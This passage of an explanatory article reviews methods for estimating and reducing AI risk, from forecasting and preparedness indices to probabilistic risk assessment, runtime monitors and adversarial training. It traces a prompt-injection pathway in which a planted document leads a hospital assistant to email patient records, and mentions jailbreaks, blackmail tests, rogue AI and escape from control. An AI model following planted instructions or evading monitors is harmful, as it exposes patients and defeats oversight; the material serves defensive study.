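If the same event would trigger all 18 catastrophes, the probability of at least one by 2030 would be only 10%, compared with about 85% if the risks were independent. The true figure is probably between the two, given how much the categories overlap. Not knowing how closely the risks are linked will also make the estimates hard to check in 2030, because five years without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 15% if they were independent but 90% if they always occurred together.

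Forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the probability of future events, have produced much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030. Their own figure for dangerous capabilities is about 60 times the top of that range. But the tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, while Saeri and colleagues used one million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

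The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional forecasting record) do. Saeri and colleagues add that their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a loose standard that 2% and 20% would also meet. The platform question they cite used yet another threshold, 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion.

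*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary for general readers, says that most established risk management frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. The paper itself cites dam safety guidelines to support a similar statement. But a dam failure is a definite event that engineers can investigate, whereas the survey's catastrophes include anything from a pandemic to several years of fraud, so the percentages are a poor basis for applying such a threshold. They are better evidence of which dangers worry specialists. Even a tenth of the estimated probability would justify substantial precautions if the harm were a million deaths.

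### Measures that adapt society to AI

Knowing that someone is vulnerable is useful mainly if somebody can do something about it. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, provide a way to search for such measures. They divide the path to harm into five stages:

Development → diffusion → use → initial harm → impact

Developers and regulators can act on the first two stages by changing what AI can do or who has access to it. Adaptation covers measures at the other three stages, taking the available AI as given. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

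Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign state. To avoid the attack, the company could make its employees' contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the company could require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. To remedy a successful theft, it could keep some misleading documents among the real ones, so that the thief could not rely on what was stolen.

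In the risk equation, defence mostly reduces vulnerability and remedy improves coping capacity. Avoidance can reduce either the hazard, by deterring criminals, or exposure, by keeping possible victims out of their reach. For attacks on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest networks for sharing information about threats, spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. A power company could use these suggestions more easily than a vulnerability rating of 4. The organisations that an attack would hit can take many of these measures themselves, even if they are rated low for responsibility.

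Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Bernardi and colleagues argue that falling training costs will make controls on AI harder to enforce. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement such controls, not replace them. They do not claim that any of the measures they suggest would work. A government would still need to know which ones its country already has and whether they help.

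### A national index of preparedness

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring a country's preparedness with indicators, which are observable facts that stand in for something harder to measure. For instance, hospital beds per person can stand in for the capacity of a health system.

They sort the indicators into three groups: vulnerability, coping capacity (here limited to the immediate aftermath of a shock) and adaptive capacity, which covers policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term. The framework's first version deals with two kinds of AI-assisted attack:

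| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of past attacks | Public health; hospital capacity; population density; extremist groups; access to weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Response teams; security professionals; how widely software updates are installed | Emergency plans; trained medical staff; stockpiles of medical supplies |
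| Adaptive capacity | Training of future professionals; security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; long-term health planning; AI tools that detect outbreaks |

Gandhi and colleagues admit that vulnerability and coping capacity may overlap. They considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response, which would have separated the two cleanly. They decided against it because societies nearly always respond, so this harm would be too hard to measure.

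Some indicators fit more than one group. Hospital capacity counts towards vulnerability, but emergency response, which belongs to coping capacity, needs the same beds. Software updates are listed under coping capacity, although their main benefit is to stop attacks from succeeding. An index that simply added up the three groups could count one strength twice.

The index also counts parts of the hazard as vulnerability. These include extremist groups, which are a source of danger, and the number of past cyberattacks, which depends on how many attackers there are as well as on how weak the defences were. The index has no separate group for exposure. It places reliance on digital services, which would be a natural measure of exposure, under vulnerability, and so merges exposure with vulnerability as the Delphi study does.

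Gandhi and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use the results before releasing a model. If a country had weak cyber defences, a company could make the model refuse more hacking requests there. This would help only when attackers and victims were in the same country. A criminal could use a less restricted version in a well-defended country to attack hospitals in a poorly defended one. The company would have to consider every country its users could attack, which for cyberattacks is nearly all of them.

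The index is easier to justify as a tool for governments, which can act on their own country's weaknesses. It does not yet cover loss of control over AI, so it leaves out some of the most speculative hazards, including those for which coping capacity is most disputed. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but found that the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity were underdeveloped.

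### The Australian trial

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia using public data, and some of the figures looked worrying. Among businesses with ten or more employees, 30.5% had experienced cyberattacks, compared with an average of 19.5% across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Only 15% of government bodies met the required cybersecurity standards in 2024. Two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had held training for chemical or biological incidents in the previous year.

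Other figures were reassuring, sometimes about the same subject. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, put Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index. Australia has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6, but the Global Health Security Index, which compares countries' readiness for disease outbreaks, ranked it fifth in the world for health system capacity. The index also ranked Australia second for its oversight of potentially dangerous research. Australia scored only 50% on that measure and did not require synthetic DNA to be screened before sale, so a high rank can simply mean that most other countries are doing worse.

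Gandhi and colleagues describe the lack of a baseline as a central problem. They did not attempt an overall score because they had not defined adequate preparedness or collected the same data for other countries. Even a clear difference from the average can be ambiguous. For example, the high share of Australian businesses reporting attacks could mean that criminals target them more often, that their defences are weaker, or that they are better at noticing attacks.

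The trial found that Australia could strengthen its medical stockpiles and supply chains, screen purchases of dangerous materials, train more people for chemical and biological emergencies, and raise cybersecurity standards and staffing across government. These suggestions are sensible, but they come from individual indicators and could have been made without an index.

### Testing whether an index predicts harm

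An overall vulnerability score would be informative if countries with worse scores later suffered more harm from comparable events. To test this, researchers would have to choose the indicators and their weights in advance, score many countries, and then record the harm each one suffered. If they chose the weights afterwards, they could make almost any index fit the results.

Comparable events are rare, but shared software sometimes causes them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted computers around the world. In Australia it affected banks, airlines and police and cost more than A$1 billion. This was an accident rather than an attack, but the update was the same everywhere, so differences between countries in loss per affected computer and in recovery time would give some indication of vulnerability and coping capacity. Total losses would be misleading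 because a country with more computers has more to lose.

The index should also predict these differences better than a simpler measure, such as national income. Rich countries tend to have more hospitals, specialists and stable institutions, so an index could appear to work merely by identifying rich countries. The Global Health Security Index, which supplied much of the Australian data, ranked the United States first in 2019, shortly before COVID-19 killed more than a million people there. One country can't refute this index, but the case shows that having resources does not guarantee that a government will use them well.

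Tests within a country could produce results sooner. If some government bodies improve their security and similar ones do not, researchers can compare how often attacks on each group succeed. They could also check the Delphi study's sector ratings by measuring whether finance and information lose more to AI-assisted attacks, relative to their size, than agriculture does.

All these tests would measure protection against ordinary harm. Using the results to predict how well a country would cope with a catastrophe assumes that the same protections would be enough on a much larger scale. A hospital may recover quickly from an attack because outside specialists arrive within hours. If criminals disrupted every hospital in the country on the same day, there would not be enough specialists, and a score based on single attacks would overstate the country's ability to cope. Emergency exercises that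 simulate many failures at once could reveal some of these shortages in advance.

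## Turning the risk equation into numbers

To calculate a risk with the risk equation, an analyst has to estimate each factor for a particular event and period, and state the harm in a unit such as deaths or dollars. Touzet and colleagues call this work risk modelling and divide it into scenario building, which sets out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which gives the scenario a likelihood and a severity.

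Most public estimates of AI risk fall well short of this. Developers mainly publish measurements of what a model can do, such as its score on a hacking test. Touzet and colleagues treat such a score as one input to a risk model, because it leaves out who would use the AI, which targets they would choose and how an attack would lead to harm. A score of 90% is not expressed in units of harm, so nobody can compare it with the cost of a safeguard. Published scenarios tend to cover one kind of danger, such as cyberattacks, and often end before the harm occurs.

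### From a list of hazards to a risk level

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for turning a list of hazards into a numbered risk level. Probabilistic risk assessment, the method it adapts, became prominent during the Apollo programme. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely each sequence of failures is to damage a reactor core.

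A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, like a reactor's pumps and valves, and its behaviour may change with every update. Wisakanto and colleagues compare estimating its risk to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". They therefore ask assessors for broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of exact figures.

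Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that answers staff questions by searching the hospital's documents and can also send email. The assessors start with a taxonomy of the system's "aspects", which are its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life it could affect. The taxonomy narrows over five levels to specific hazards. The hazards on the lowest level are only examples, so assessors have to add those that fit their own system.

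Assessors look for hazards missing from the list by taking each aspect in turn and imagining it at the highest level plausible for the system, with the others held fixed. They consider harm from competence, where the AI succeeds at something people do not want, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at a task they want done. They can also combine aspects, because reasoning ability, knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a network might together allow an attack that no two of them would.

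For the hospital, one hazard is that the assistant takes in whatever documents it finds. The next step is to trace a pathway from there to a harm:

Attacker plants a document with hidden instructions → assistant stores it → assistant retrieves it and follows the instructions → assistant emails patient records to the attacker

Assessors can work forwards from the assistant's abilities or backwards from the harm. Working backwards from leaked records might reveal a second pathway, such as a nurse asking the assistant to send a file to the wrong address. Wisakanto and colleagues also list ways that harm spreads. For example, if many hospitals use the same assistant, the same planted document could work in all of them.

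The assessors then judge how severe the outcome would be, on a scale with six levels:

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
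| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the scale equates one death with $10 million. At that rate, level 4 would begin at $400 billion, so the $40 billion in the table is probably a misprint. If so, an assessor who followed the table as printed would rate a loss of $50 billion one level too high. The unemployment figures probably contain another misprint, because level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year and level 5 starts at 15,000.

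The classification of a financial loss also depends on the exchange rate between deaths and dollars. The Delphi survey's threshold for catastrophe equated one death with $100,000, a hundredth of the value used here. A loss of $100 billion was catastrophic in that survey but would be "severe" on this scale with the misprint corrected.

Likelihood has nine levels, from at least one in ten down to less than one in a trillion. Assessors reach a level by estimating each step of the pathway on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose they give the four steps in the hospital chances of 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 over the next year. Then

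0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.015

A 1.5% chance falls in the band between one in a hundred and one in ten. Some inputs can come from tests. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team (people who attack a system to test it) that gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. They would use this as partial evidence for one step, after checking how closely the test resembled real use. The number of attempts also matters. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

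Finally, the assessors record their evidence, assumptions and possible biases, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. This record is necessary because managers see only one band of likelihood in the result, even when the uncertainty spans several. In the hospital example, if all four estimates were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the true chance could be as low as about 0.1% or as high as about 24%, a range that touches four bands.

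A spreadsheet converts each pair of severity and likelihood levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Its summary shows the highest level in each group of aspects, so that mild scenarios do not obscure a serious one. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate. This is sensible for a warning system, but it makes comparisons between AI systems less reliable, since a larger team is more likely to include someone with a higher estimate.

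Taking the maximum also hides how risk accumulates across pathways. Ten independent pathways, each with a 2% chance of producing an incident, together have an 18% chance of producing at least one, yet the summary would show the same level for ten pathways as for one. A separate table counting the scenarios at each level would help a careful reader notice the difference.

Wisakanto and colleagues revised the procedure after experts in other high-risk fields reviewed it, but the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user testing, and the case studies were still to come. They accept that two teams may get different results and that people are poor at distinguishing between very small probabilities. The procedure is therefore still a proposal, though it has a working tool, and for now it is useful mostly because the written reasons let an outsider find the step they disagree with.

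### Writing scenarios for insurers

A taxonomy helps assessors search for hazards, but they can't estimate the likelihood of an event nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to shrink Kaplan and Garrick's category of unlisted events. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes, and a group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be.

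Their template is an exercise that American insurers already carry out for terrorism. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and a light wind carried the caesium about 10 kilometres to the north-east. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, and these details made that possible even though no such attack had happened.

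Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophic events into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Each new scenario moves an event from the first group to the second. To add up the losses, they start from a standard insurance model:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, each Z is the loss from one of them, and X(t) is the total loss. Suppose the underwriters expect a certain kind of AI-assisted attack once in 100 years, with a loss of $200 billion. The average loss is $2 billion a year, although nearly every year would have no loss. An analyst who used only past events would estimate the loss at zero, because the attack has never happened.

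The method could also correct exaggerated fears, since someone has to give each frightening story a probability. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which makes sense because each added detail makes a scenario less probable but can make it more convincing. The chance of a bomb at that corner at that hour is close to zero, so the underwriters must treat the story as an example of a class of attacks, estimate the probability of that class, and keep the classes from overlapping.

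For AI, this is still only a mathematical model and a proposed institution. The terrorism exercise shows that companies can price an imagined event, but not that the price is accurate. Insurers also know much more about the cost of closing a city centre than about what would follow if an AI system escaped human control.

### Updating the estimate while the system runs

Estimates also go out of date. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which researchers posing as terrorists planned biological attacks. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. A probability based on that result would apply only to the models available at the time.

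Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose monitoring software that keeps revising its estimates while an AI system is in use. They define risk as expected harm, the harm from each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The owner sets a risk budget, the largest expected harm they will accept. Banerjee and Raju divide both the risk and the budget among three sources: the system's data, its hardware and the AI model. Each source has its own limit so that unused budget in one can't conceal an excess in another.

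The monitor has access only to the AI system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the next response, measures how surprising the actual response is, and infers which of the three sources probably explains it. It can then intervene, for example by cutting off a source of data, and it learns from the result.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. The assistant usually answers cautiously when clinicians ask about combining two drugs, so the monitor assigns a probability of only 4% to a confident answer without a citation. Such an answer has a surprise of −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, above the alarm threshold of 2.5. When it appears, the monitor puts the probability that the data are in a risky state at 0.977, far above the limit of 0.3. The ratings for hardware (0.011) and the model (0.036) are well within their limits of 0.2.

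Banerjee and Raju point out that all these figures are illustrative. Surprise measures how unusual a response is rather than how harmful, so an assistant that had given confident and dangerous advice from the start would not set off an alarm. A rating of 0.977 is also not an amount of harm. To connect it to the risk budget, medical experts would have to establish how much harm tends to follow when the rating is that high.

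Banerjee and Raju prove 28 theorems about the monitor, each under stated assumptions, and some of the results follow largely from those assumptions. In one theorem, any excess over the budget shrinks to zero if the expected excess falls by a fixed fraction at every step. Another puts an upper bound on how long the monitor takes to detect a lasting change in risk, but it assumes that the monitor uses the correct new value from the moment of the change, whereas a real monitor would first have to find that value.

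A third theorem is more useful because it identifies something to measure. Suppose an intervention lowers risk by 1 unit when it works but can raise it by as much as 3 units when it fails. It must then work at least 75% of the time for the theorem to guarantee that risk will not rise on average. Only trials can show whether it does. Banerjee and Raju describe suitable trials, in which researchers would degrade the data, restrict the hardware or substitute a weaker model, then check whether the right rating rises.

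### Why multiplying averages can mislead

Multiplying separate averages of hazard, exposure and vulnerability can give the wrong risk, even if the estimates are good. Suppose exposure is always 1 and a hospital is equally likely to have a quiet year or a bad one. In a quiet year, there are few attacks and the security staff keep up with them. In a bad year, there are many attacks and the staff are overwhelmed, so each attack is more likely to succeed.

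| | Hazard | Vulnerability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bad year | 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Average | 5 | 0.5 | 4.1 |

The product of the averages is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, but the average risk is 4.1. The difference of 1.6 is the covariance of hazard and vulnerability, a measure of how far they rise and fall together:

Average of (H × V) = average H × average V + covariance of H and V

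If the two vulnerabilities were swapped, so that the hospital was best defended in bad years, the covariance would be −1.6 and the average risk 0.9. The same averages can therefore give a risk of 0.9 or 4.1.

The error can also lead an analyst to prioritize the wrong hospital. A second hospital with a constant hazard of 5 and a constant vulnerability of 0.6 has a risk of 3. Multiplying the averages gives the first hospital a lower risk of 2.5, although its actual risk is 4.1.

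More computing power does not solve this by itself. A Monte Carlo simulation, one of the techniques that Touzet and colleagues review, generates thousands of random versions of the year and averages the results. If it draws hazard and vulnerability separately, the average will again be 2.5. The analyst has to specify how the two vary together, which usually requires more data than estimating either one alone. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on measuring AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

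### Attackers who respond to defences

Hazard and vulnerability can also be linked because an attacker chooses where to strike. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised this problem in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (2008), a critique of a similar formula that US agencies used to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. He argued that methods based on the formula can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. One reason is that the formula omits correlations between its terms, which can reverse a ranking, as with the two hospitals. Another is that it holds the threat fixed even when the defender changes the vulnerability.

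Suppose an attacker will strike one of two power stations, with an 80% chance of choosing A and a 20% chance of choosing B. An attack on either has a 0.5 chance of success and would cost $10 million if it succeeded. The government can afford to lower that chance by 0.25 at one station or by 0.125 at both.

| Plan | Expected loss by the formula | Expected loss if the attacker picks the weaker station |
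|---|---|---|
| No new protection | $5 million | $5 million |
| Protect only A | $3 million | $5 million |
| Protect both equally | $3.75 million | $3.75 million |

The formula favours protecting only A. If the attacker notices and switches to B, the government has wasted its money and would have done better to protect both. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each plan before choosing a plan.

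Such models need their own assumptions about what the attacker wants and knows. The formula is less misleading when attackers can't see the new protection, and so can't respond to it, or when criminals run an automated tool against every target at once rather than switching between them. It is most misleading for a patient, well-informed adversary, such as a hostile and very capable AI.

Assessors can make the same mistake with the procedure of Wisakanto and colleagues. If the hospital blocks planted documents, its assessors should lower the likelihood of that pathway and also raise the likelihood of others.

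### Feedback and the missing chain

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who argued that reliable parts do not make a system safe, objects to treating an accident as a chain of events. In her view, accidents in complex systems often have no single chain of causes. People, software and managers constantly respond to one another, and an accident happens when this network of control and feedback stops keeping the system within safe limits.

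In an invented example, a company's AI writes software with 100 errors every three months, and reviewers find 80 of them. The managers halve the amount of review to save money, and the reviewers find 40. The managers mistake the drop for an improvement in the AI and halve the review again, after which the reviewers find only 20. Meanwhile, the number of missed errors has risen from 20 to 60 to 80. An assessor who drew a chain at the start would have given "reviewer misses the error" a probability of 0.2. Six months later the correct figure is 0.8, although neither the AI nor any reviewer has become worse.

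Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the decisions that control a system. For each decision, analysts consider how making it, omitting it or making it at the wrong time could be dangerous, and what mistaken belief might lead someone to do so. In the example, they would examine the decision to cut review and find that the managers' only evidence was a count that falls when review falls. Thoroughly checking a separate sample of the code every time would correct the mistake. STPA identifies the loop but does not give it a probability, so it cannot by itself show whether the risk is large enough to justify the expense.

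Modellers have partly accepted the objection. Touzet and colleagues include STPA among the tools they would adapt for building AI scenarios, alongside the older diagrams of failures and events. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that those diagrams can be insufficient for AI, and suggest joining separate pathways into networks that can represent feedback. One way to represent feedback is to repeat the model for each period, so that this quarter's error count affects the next quarter's review, which affects the following count. This turns the loop into a long chain that a computer can calculate.

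This works when analysts know that the loop exists and roughly how strong it is. They may know neither for the largest effects on society, and Wisakanto and colleagues leave most of the network modelling to future research. Leveson's objection therefore still applies to a precise probability for a slow, society-wide catastrophe, though it is weaker for a short pathway such as the theft of the hospital's records.

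### What regulators could do with the estimates

Touzet and colleagues outline one way to use risk models in regulation. Developers would have to produce the models, independent experts would audit them, and a regulator would compare the results with a preset limit before allowing a system to be deployed. Touzet and colleagues leave the limit to policymakers, since it depends on how much risk a society is willing to accept.

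Such a rule would also have to specify which estimate counts. If the limit were 5%, the hospital's assistant would pass if judged by its central estimate of 1.5% but fail if judged by its upper estimate of 24%. A developer that could choose which figure to report would have little reason to look for the higher one.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates of risk with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely an accident seems. The hospital could require, for example, that the assistant be unable to send email outside the hospital. This would block the last step of the pathway, so the hospital would not need to know whether the chance of the third step was 0.2 or 0.4.

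Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees for the worst dangers from AI, but current models are too opaque for anyone to prove much about how they will behave. The researchers therefore call for work on AI designs that developers can verify are safe. Until such designs exist, the firmest limits are in the software around the model, such as controls on its access to email. Engineers can inspect these limits as they would any other software, but they would still have to test whether a capable model could get around them.

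## Robustness research and the vulnerability term

In the 2022 guide, Hendrycks and Mazeika also use the risk equation to sort research. They divide AI safety research into four areas and match each to what it should reduce:

| Area | Aim | Term it reduces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attacks and unusual situations | Vulnerability | Training a model on inputs chosen to fool it |
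| Monitoring | Identify hazards | Exposure | Detecting anomalies |
| Alignment | Make AI systems less hazardous in themselves | Hazard | Making models honest, or averse to gaining power |
| Systemic safety | Reduce dangers in the surrounding system | All three | AI tools that defend computer networks |

In a forum post on the same areas, Hendrycks distinguishes robustness from alignment by the source of the hazard. Alignment deals with hazards from the model itself, such as wrong goals, and robustness with hazards from any other source. For example, a chatbot lacks robustness if a stranger tricks it into giving dangerous advice, but the problem is alignment if it volunteers the advice in pursuit of its own goal.

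### Anomaly detection

The guide's running example is anomaly detection. A detector flags inputs or behaviour unlike those it has processed before, so that a person can review them or the system can switch to a cautious fallback. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant normally opens a few patient records an hour and suddenly requests thousands. A detector could stop it until someone has checked. This would not fix the fault in the assistant, but the assistant would reach fewer records, which is why Hendrycks and Mazeika count detection as reducing exposure.

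An alarm helps only if it comes early and somebody can act on it. A flood warning reduces exposure for people who leave, but not for those who can't. Hendrycks lists the objection that detecting a rogue AI is useless once it is virtually unstoppable, and the guide's goals accordingly include "substantial lead time".

One completed example in the guide covers Outlier Exposure, in which researchers train a detector on a wide variety of real anomalies to make it better at spotting kinds that were not in its training. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that a detector trained on examples of a known danger is sometimes more useful for detecting that danger. They want anomaly detectors mainly for dangers nobody has thought of.

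Anthropic now monitors for misuse by having its model Claude assess each conversation after replying. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it does not reflect misuse that both missed. A model's assessment of its own conversations is also least trustworthy when the model itself is the source of the problem.

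Even a 1% false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. If 100 of a million conversations were harmful, a monitor with these rates would flag 78 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones. Claude therefore also gives each conversation a priority score so that human reviewers know where to start.

### The X-Risk Sheet

The guide includes the X-Risk Sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a 15-item questionnaire that researchers fill in about their own work. Researchers first explain how the work could reduce existential risk, which hazards or vulnerabilities it affects directly, and which background factors, such as safety culture, it affects indirectly. They also describe a future in which the work could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life.

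A researcher then ticks any of four boxes that describe a possible weakness in the work: the results are fragile, no practical system is likely to do the task much better than people, the method depends on human reliability, or the method sacrifices so much capability or profit that competitors would be tempted to skip it.

Most of the remaining items concern the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as reasoning, planning and accuracy on typical tasks. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than capabilities, then describe how it might instead hasten dangerous AI.

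Hendrycks and Mazeika include these items because some work that counts as safety research mostly makes models smarter. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (being as confident as one's record justifies). Improving accuracy makes a model more truthful but also more capable, so they recommend working on honesty and calibration instead. Training a model on users' preferences has a similar side effect, because users prefer smarter models.

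Some researchers argue that they need more capable models to study the dangers those models pose. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many safety problems can be studied without such models, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. The second answer also weakens the case for holding back, because a safety team's restraint changes little if others will advance capabilities regardless.

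The sheet is more useful as an aid to thinking than as a test, because researchers assess themselves and, under the instructions, no single answer is decisive. Two of the five completed examples are for papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika had written with colleagues. An outsider can check the balance only by measuring both sides.

### Do safety tests measure safety?

Hendrycks and Mazeika later worked with Ren, Basart and colleagues on *Safetywashing* (2024), which examined whether safety tests measure more than general capability. The paper combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of ability into one capability score per model, then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety test. About half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise the rise in its safety scores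 as progress on safety, the practice the paper's title refers to.

Tests of robustness fell on both sides. For the image tests, Ren and colleagues used ordinary accuracy as the measure of capability.

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| Text questions that fooled earlier models | 81.5% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
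| Jailbreaks written by an AI | −42.8% |
| Small image changes calculated to fool the model | −41.8% |

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The negative figures mean that more capable models tended to resist jailbreaks less well. General improvements in models will probably solve difficult photographs without help from safety researchers, but these figures give no sign that they will solve jailbreaks.

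Later studies find that greater capability does not automatically make models safer, but their results differ on whether more capable models tend to be safer or less safe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared models' scores on two knowledge tests with their behaviour. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, the scores had a correlation of +0.60 with success at retail tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and +0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models, the last two correlations moved to −0.16 and +0.34, although both changes were within the margin of error.

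Some of the disagreement comes from what each test rewards. One test that Wang and colleagues examined scores how much of a harmful task an AI agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best score of 18 models on this test. On a different test, it was the worst at recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on that second test's main measure.

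Competence can also look like safety. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) covers models that plan a robot's actions, and splits the rate of safe plans into two factors:

Safe plans ≈ workable plans × safety awareness

If safety awareness stays at 50% while the share of workable plans rises from 50% to 90%, the share of safe plans rises from 25% to 45%. These figures are hypothetical, but they illustrate the study's main finding that larger open models planned much better, while their safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57% regardless of size.

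In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures models' tendency to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity, the correlation between general quality and safety was only about 0.10. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about human rights in daily life that includes more recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower. By contrast, in *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, larger models were safer in all five series compared.

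None of these correlations shows that capability causes safety or danger, since developers may also give their larger models more safety training. They do support the guide's requirement that researchers report both measurements, and they suggest comparing the two separately for each risk, because a method can be independent of capability on one safety test but not on another.

### Adversarial training

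Adversarial training is the best-known method for making models robust. Madry and colleagues set out its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which is the subject of one of the guide's completed sheets. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on a set of examples. Adversarial training first finds the worst permitted change to each example, then reduces the error on the changed version:

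minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input such as a photograph, y is the right answer, θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, and L measures the error. The change δ must stay within a small limit. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the error, and the defender chooses θ to minimize it.

Suppose a model's error on a photograph of a stop sign is 0.1, but the worst permitted change to the image raises it to 3. Ordinary training uses the error on the original photograph, so it has little left to correct. Adversarial training adjusts the model to reduce the error on the changed photograph, then finds the new worst change and repeats until even that causes only a small error. This protects the model against the kinds of change that the researchers allowed for, but may not protect it against others.

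In the completed sheet, Hendrycks and Mazeika list reduced vulnerability and less gaming of flawed objectives as direct effects. They tick two boxes for weaknesses, one because no practical system is likely to do much better than humans at the task, and the other because of competitive pressure. Adversarial training makes image models less accurate on ordinary pictures and considerably more expensive to train. For these reasons, most companies that used image classifiers did not use the method.

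Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the method improves the balance between safety and capabilities. It does, but a balance can improve because safety rises or because capability falls, and only a rise in safety is attractive to a company. The method reduces accuracy, which prevents it from accelerating AI but also keeps people from using it.

More recent work has measured how the cost changes with the size of the model. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on small language models trained to classify text. The computing needed to bring the success rate of attacks below 10% grew as

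N^0.60

where N is the size of the model. A model ten times larger therefore needed about four times as much adversarial training (between 2.6 and 6 times, with 95% confidence). If the total budget grows in proportion to size, the share that goes on robustness falls to about 40% of what it was.

That is encouraging for defenders, but attackers can also use more computing. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that when both sides doubled their computing, attackers gained the advantage at every model size studied. The trend across sizes suggested that defenders might gain it in the long run. Both results come from simple classification tasks, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading models.

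### An optimizer as an attacker

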